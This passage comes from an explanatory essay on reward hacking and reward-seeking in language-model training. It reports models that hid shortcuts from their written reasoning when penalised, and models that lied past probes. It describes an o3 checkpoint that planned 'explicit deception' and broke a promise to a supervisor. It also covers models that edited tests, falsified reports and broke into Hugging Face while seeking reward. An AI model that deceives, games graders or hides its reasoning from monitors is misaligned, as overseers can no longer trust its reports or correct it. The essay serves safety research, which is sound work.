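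Byrnes, who offers no neat solution, describes the trade-off as a choice about how long reward should keep shaping what an agent wants. If the shaping never stops, the agent's desires fit the reward function so closely that the agent exploits every error in the function. If the designer stops the shaping early, the agent keeps roughly sensible desires but has to extend them to situations they were never fitted to, and the result depends on the order in which it learned things.

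### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers an easier way to learn how a model reaches its answers than examining its internal representations. But a reward that depends on this text has the same problem as one that depends on internal representations, because the model can change what it writes without changing what it does.

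In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run in which Google accidentally extended a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of passing a task without really doing it) to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the proportion of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. They give this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

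Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common during training. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the 61% fall would then come from the model writing less about each shortcut rather than mentioning fewer of them.

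In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, the discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning made the model stop discussing shortcuts in the other run. The comparison doesn't explain why shortcuts increased, which could have happened without the penalty if they earned reward.

### Training on internal readouts

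A model's internal activity might be harder to disguise than its words, because the model uses that activity to work out its answers. Developers read the activity with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to recognise something, such as a false statement, from the numbers inside the model.

Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested a related method in 2025. They used a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity to help label its answers, then trained the model on the resulting preferences. When the detector missed too many lies and the model was free to move far from the original, training often produced a model that lied in ways the detector didn't catch. With a more accurate detector, or a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, training produced honest models.

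A reader of Byrnes's essay mentions a more encouraging result from research on detecting invented facts. The researchers trained a probe together with a small set of adjustable weights in the language model, so that the two could adapt to each other. The model became more cautious about what it claimed, although nothing else in the training encouraged caution. The training rewarded accurate detection, so the model would have scored worse by hiding the relevant activity from the probe. Penalizing the model for whatever the probe detects instead encourages it to hide that activity.

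*training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to* offers a rule that fits these cases. The harm depends on how far the model can disguise the relevant activity without damaging its thinking, and on how strongly training pushes it to do so. Gemini could leave out a few words about shortcuts with almost no damage to its thinking. Cundy and Gleave's better detector and stronger penalty for moving away from the original model both made disguise harder. A developer needs to know how much disguising a particular concept would impair a particular model, but the rule gives no way to predict this in advance.

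### Whether to train on the readout or only check with it

Some researchers think developers should never train on such signals. Eliezer Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", since training favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls the practice "The Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on the model's final output and use the readout only to detect misbehaviour.

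Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, sees a missed opportunity in current practice. In *intentional design*, it objects that developers train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and start again, with no way to steer during training. It would like training to work more like a thermostat, which measures the temperature and corrects it continuously. But a model, unlike a room, could learn to fool the device that measures it.

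*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes research on training with model internals from using the method on the most advanced models. It concedes that widespread use could break the tools auditors rely on, but argues that research is unlikely to lead to such use quickly, partly because AI companies would have to change highly optimised training systems. This seems a reasonable case for small experiments, which are also the only way to learn how hard it is for a learner to disguise its internal representations.

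Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about today's language models, but his *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) describes a design that avoids the most obvious failure. It keeps beliefs and desires in separate parts of the system. Beliefs learn from prediction errors, as Hibbard's model did. Desires are, roughly, a weighted sum of beliefs that measures how good a plan is, and only desires learn from reward. The readout takes the beliefs as input and affects the reward, but the reward never adjusts the beliefs, so neither term of the gradient can train them to deceive the readout.

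The design still has a gap, which Byrnes described in a footnote added a week later. Suppose the agent already knows two ways to deceive someone, and only one of them sets off the alarm. If it happens to try the other, it gets rewarded and does it more often. Reward can therefore select an undetected plan that already exists, even though it can't create one by reshaping the agent's beliefs. Similarly, people can relieve their discomfort at someone else's suffering by thinking about something else instead of helping. Byrnes concedes that human social instincts are less reliable than they seem in theory, and presents the design as worth studying, not as a solution.

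Applying this approach to a language model would require finding separate parameters for beliefs and desires. One reader suggests *gradient routing*, which restricts each kind of update to chosen parameters, but says it isn't clear that such separate parameters exist or that a developer could create them without making the model worse. Another reader describes a method that leaves the parameters unchanged. An automated process improves the model's written instructions until the model does well, and people read the finished instructions before anyone uses them. The process favours clear instructions because the model has to be able to follow them, and it gets no feedback about what people disapprove of while it writes them.

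Using a readout only to check a finished model preserves its accuracy, but the check can still fail if developers rely on it too much. Suppose half of all training runs produce an honest model, and a probe that never took part in training catches 90% of the dishonest ones and passes all the honest ones. If a developer retrains from scratch until a model passes, the probability that it is honest is

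$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 0.91$$

If only one run in 100 produces an honest model, the chance that a model chosen by the same procedure is honest is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9%. The probe is as accurate as before, but most of the models that pass are dishonest ones it missed. A developer whose models keep failing therefore needs to change the training method, because repeating the same training until a model passes will usually yield a dishonest one.

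## What a trained model comes to treat as its reward

Training a model with a reward signal doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward. The boat that circled in the lagoon earned a high score without any concept of a score. A large language model, however, has read about reinforcement learning and can work out that something is probably grading its answers. It may then do what it believes the grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*.

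Meinke (2026) points out in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* that a model can be reward-seeking without reward hacking, or the reverse, though the two are easy to confuse.

| | Thinks about what earns reward | Doesn't think about it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | Decides that storing the answers to the tests will score higher, and does it | The boat circles in the lagoon |
| Doesn't hack | Considers storing the answers, but expects a grader to notice | Solves the task as intended |

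A model that refrains from misbehaving because it expects a grader to notice is the hardest to detect, since it behaves exactly as the developer wanted.

### Why reward need not become a goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that these are usually about the task. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens something like "if there is rubbish in view, grab it", because that computation led to the reward. The robot may later learn that the button changes how it thinks, but it has no obvious reason to press the button itself, since nothing in its training strengthened thoughts about getting reward. It may even avoid pressing the button to keep its thinking from being changed.

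Turner argues that although training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also favours agents that head for red objects. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for reproduction but did not produce people who care only about having as many descendants as possible.

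Turner also asks why anyone would expect the robot to think "putting rubbish away leads to reward", when it could equally think "putting rubbish away leads to a blue wall" if it trains in a blue room. This comparison is weaker because a robot that trains in many rooms will see walls of many colours, but reward follows success in all of them. Turner concedes elsewhere that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward in many ways at once.

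### Convergence, accidents and planning

Some learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return, whatever the reward is for. One of them, *value iteration*, keeps a table of values and repeatedly updates each situation from the ones that can follow it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\,[\,r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Suppose the robot earns 1 per step by tidying. It could earn 10 per step by holding down its own reward button, but the button is 100 steps away and the robot earns nothing on the way. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, tidying forever is worth 1/0.01 = 100, while going to the button is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰ × 10/0.01 ≈ 366. Value iteration propagates the button's high value back to the robot's current state, so the robot goes to the button.

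Turner answers that such guarantees don't apply to real agents, which can't try everything. People know that some drugs would be extremely rewarding, but the way their brains learn doesn't force them to cross the world to take those drugs.

This answer does not rule out accidents. Suppose the button is within the robot's reach, and at each step the robot presses it with probability one in a million and otherwise tidies. Tidying earns exactly the average reward, so it changes nothing. The first press might take a million steps to happen. With a step size of 0.4, it raises the preference for pressing by 0.4 × (10 − 1) = 3.6 and lowers the preference for tidying by the same amount, which multiplies the odds of pressing by e^7.2, or about 1,300. The robot should then press again within about 750 steps, and after that second press it will press on nearly two steps in three. Turner advises keeping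 the button away from an agent until it can understand what pressing would do.

A note added to the essay in 2023 limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and don't learn to predict the environment. An agent designed to predict the reward from each plan and pick the plan with the highest prediction does pursue reward. The ideal agents that used the delusion box worked this way, as does AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect planner. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but doubts that any real training process leads to something like AIXI. Cohen and colleagues' warning about advanced agents therefore depends on whether developers build, or training produces, a planner that predicts reward.

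Training could produce a model that seeks reward even though the learning algorithm itself makes no plans. Turner's essay describes how this might happen to a person eating pizza. If they were thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", the reward strengthens that thought along with the others, and they become a little more motivated by reward. This requires the thought to be there already. The rubbish robot has no such thoughts, but a language model can write "the tests will decide my score" before its first round of reinforcement learning. Turner had not tried to analyse agents that start out as language models.

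### Two copies with opposite beliefs

It is hard to tell whether a language model has become a reward-seeker, because a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developer's wishes when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Reading the model's reasoning helps only partly, since a model can act on a belief without writing it down. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore define reward-seeking as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to its beliefs about the grader, and measure it by changing those beliefs.

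To teach a model a false belief, researchers generate about 4,600 documents, such as blog posts, memos and news articles, set in a world where the belief is true, and train the model to predict the text. The documents describe what the grader prefers but never show a model acting on that preference, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Stating the preference in a prompt would be simpler, but the model might not believe it or might recognise a test. One model told to choose between users and graders picked the users, reasoning that graders would reward that choice.

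Researchers were unable to change a model's beliefs one at a time. They had trained the model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required a certain coding style. The model inferred that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader likes may infer that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues solved this by setting two authorities against each other. One copy of a model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the gap between the copies is

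$$R(\text{grader: comprehensions, users: loops}) - R(\text{grader: loops, users: comprehensions})$$

The gap is 1 for a model that always follows the grader, −1 for one that always follows users, and 0 for one that ignores both. The team usually compares log-odds instead of plain shares, because a share already near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and note that the original model already favoured the grader. The method itself could also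 produce this result if it were biased towards the grader, for instance because the documents about the grader were more convincing. But such a bias would affect every checkpoint that learned from the same documents, so it can't easily explain a change from one checkpoint to the next.

### The o3 checkpoints

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The team trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding styles, two directions and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three. The gaps for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase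 was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, testing honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a particular file-editing tool, but it could complete its coding task only by using that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

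| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap (percentage points) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership counted any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its grade would depend on the tests, described its plan as "explicit deception", made the promise and broke it. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

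Before training on any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader rewarded finishing. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour much, which suggests that it was already acting as if finishing would be rewarded. The 9% isn't very reassuring either, because that copy had also learned that the leadership wanted the task finished. It was keeping its promise to satisfy the grader, despite what it believed its developer wanted. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents cut promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

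Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when it trained them on coding tasks. On short Python tasks where the grader preferred either comprehensions or loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original and 15 for the version that cheated. The documents didn't mention editing tests, so learning one way to cheat seems to have made both models more inclined to satisfy a grader in general. The weaker result for Kimi fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less. The documents also described OpenAI's graders, which Kimi may not regard as its own because it comes from another company.

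### What the experiment can't settle

These results count against the expectation that reward will remain a minor motive, at least for models and tasks like these. They don't show that the models are reward optimizers in Turner's sense, because none of them had to choose between getting reward and doing the task. A model might follow the grader for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking.

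The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and mostly from short programming tasks. A model may recall a belief implanted by the documents when asked about it, but still fail to use it in a complicated task. A result near zero could therefore mean that a model doesn't seek reward or that the documents didn't work. The documents may also have changed the models in ways the team didn't check for, and more capable models might notice that someone had implanted a belief.

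*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. Olmo may differ from o3, perhaps because it had less reinforcement learning, or it may not have adopted the beliefs. Either way, it is too early to conclude that reinforcement learning generally makes models seek reward.

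Some evidence doesn't rely on implanted beliefs. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that detected signs the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned one. Anthropic also found that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned in training. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

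### How a strategy spreads during training

Whether reward-seeking spreads depends on how common it is at the start and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows an equation from population genetics to describe this. If $L$ is the log-odds that a model shows some behaviour, then

$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \kappa\eta\, g$$

where $g$ is the behaviour's advantage in average reward, measured in standard deviations among replies to the same prompt, and κη is a constant that depends on the training method. The report fitted the constant to a single run and used it to predict how much reward would rise, comparing the predictions with results from 318 runs.

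Variety in the training tasks matters because some strategies work on only one kind of task, while others work on all of them. Suppose a model can succeed at each task either through a habit that is useful only for that task or by working out what the grader checks. Each habit starts out 1,000 times as common as reasoning about the grader. Training lasts 20 rounds, and each round on a task doubles the weight of both strategies for it.

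| Number of different tasks | Doublings of each habit | Doublings of reasoning about the grader | Habit compared with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1,000 to 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | about 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 to 33 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 1 to 524 |

Every row has the same total amount of training. That training is divided among the habits, whereas every round strengthens reasoning about the grader. This assumes that what the model learns about graders on one task carries over completely to the others, and that neither strategy becomes so common that training slows down.

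*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) develops a general framework, the *Trait Selection Decomposition*, that aims to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. In an earlier toy model from *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could also make reward-seeking dominate, however unlikely it was at the start.

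Variety in the tasks doesn't by itself favour reward-seeking over trying to do what users want, because both strategies can be applied to every task. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* makes the related point that developers might use the same dynamics to select for good traits. The two strategies differ on tasks where the grader rewards something users don't want. Suppose such tasks give reward-seeking an advantage that raises its log-odds by 0.005 in each batch of training. If 1% of attempts involve reward-seeking at the start, about 60% will after 1,000 batches. If the grader made no mistakes, reward-seeking would have no such advantage, and it could do worse, because a model that guesses what a grader checks will sometimes guess wrong.

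Some writers worry more about *schemers*, models that seek reward in training only to protect a long-term goal of their own. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour plain reward-seeking over scheming. A schemer needs extra reasoning to stop seeking reward once that no longer serves its goal. It never uses this reasoning during training, so the reasoning might gradually disappear.

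### When no grader is present

When a model succeeds in training, the tests usually pass, a grading program approves and a high number reaches the learning algorithm. A model that values any one of these will behave the same way during training, so training doesn't determine which one it values. Once a company releases the model, there may be no tests, grading program or number. Højmark and colleagues write that the approval a reward-seeker sought is then undefined.

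Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research observes that models reason about a literal grader and search for one, but also think about what sort of grader a situation is likely to have. They don't seem to distinguish strictly between situations with and without a grader. How a reward-seeking model behaves after release may therefore depend on what it treats as its reward.

| What the model treats as reward | What it might do with no grader |
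|---|---|
| The approval of a grader it assumes is always there | Carry on as in training |
| Whatever a grader would have approved | Guess, and repeat the grader's mistakes |
| Approval from whoever is watching | Please the user or a monitoring program |
| A means to some other goal | Pursue that goal instead |

Like the ticket-booking model that hid errors from its users, a model that chooses actions by predicting what a grader would have approved may report success when a booking has failed, even though nobody is scoring it. It can look well behaved for a long time because most bookings succeed.

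Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that reward-seekers are safer than schemers in many ways. A reward-seeker cares only about the reward for its current actions, so different copies of it have no common goal, and many reward-seekers would take few resources to satisfy. But they could still cause some of the same catastrophes, and a vastly superhuman one would pose an enormous risk.

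### What designers can do

Turner concludes from the 2022 argument that designers should stop looking for a reward function that is safe to maximise and ask instead what kinds of thinking their training strengthens. The reward function is still just as important, because a mistake in it strengthens the wrong habits in a model that never thinks about reward and gives an advantage to a model that does.

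When a model has learned the wrong goal, designers usually train it on more varied tasks, so that pursuing that goal gets less reward. This may fail against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will get full reward on the new tasks too. Finding and fixing tasks on which the grader rewards the wrong thing should help more, since on those tasks reward-seeking gets more reward than the intended behavior.

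Ordinary safety tests have a similar weakness. A model that keeps its promises in an honesty test may do so only because it recognised that honesty was being graded. Developers can learn more by changing what the model believes about the grader and repeating the test. Højmark and colleagues also suggest measuring the gap throughout training, because a sudden rise might mean the grader has begun to reward something the model recognises as unintended. They haven't yet shown that this works.

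Another approach changes how the model understands its training. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell the model during training that it may exploit the grader, so that exploiting it doesn't teach the model to defy instructions. Højmark and colleagues say this can partly reduce the harm but can still have undesirable effects later. *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests labeling the tasks that only build skills, so that the model associates any ruthless pursuit of reward with the label and not with its ordinary work. The risk is that the model will behave ruthlessly whenever it thinks it is back in such a task.

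Developers can also try to remove what a model learns from cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) do this with a version of gradient routing in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. When a monitor detects a hack, the training program confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters instead of penalising the hack, and the developers delete these parameters after training. Because detected hacks lose no reward, training puts less pressure on the model to learn hacks that the monitor can't detect. In the team's experiments, deleting the parameters could remove even hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. So far the team has tried this only with small models and simple monitors.
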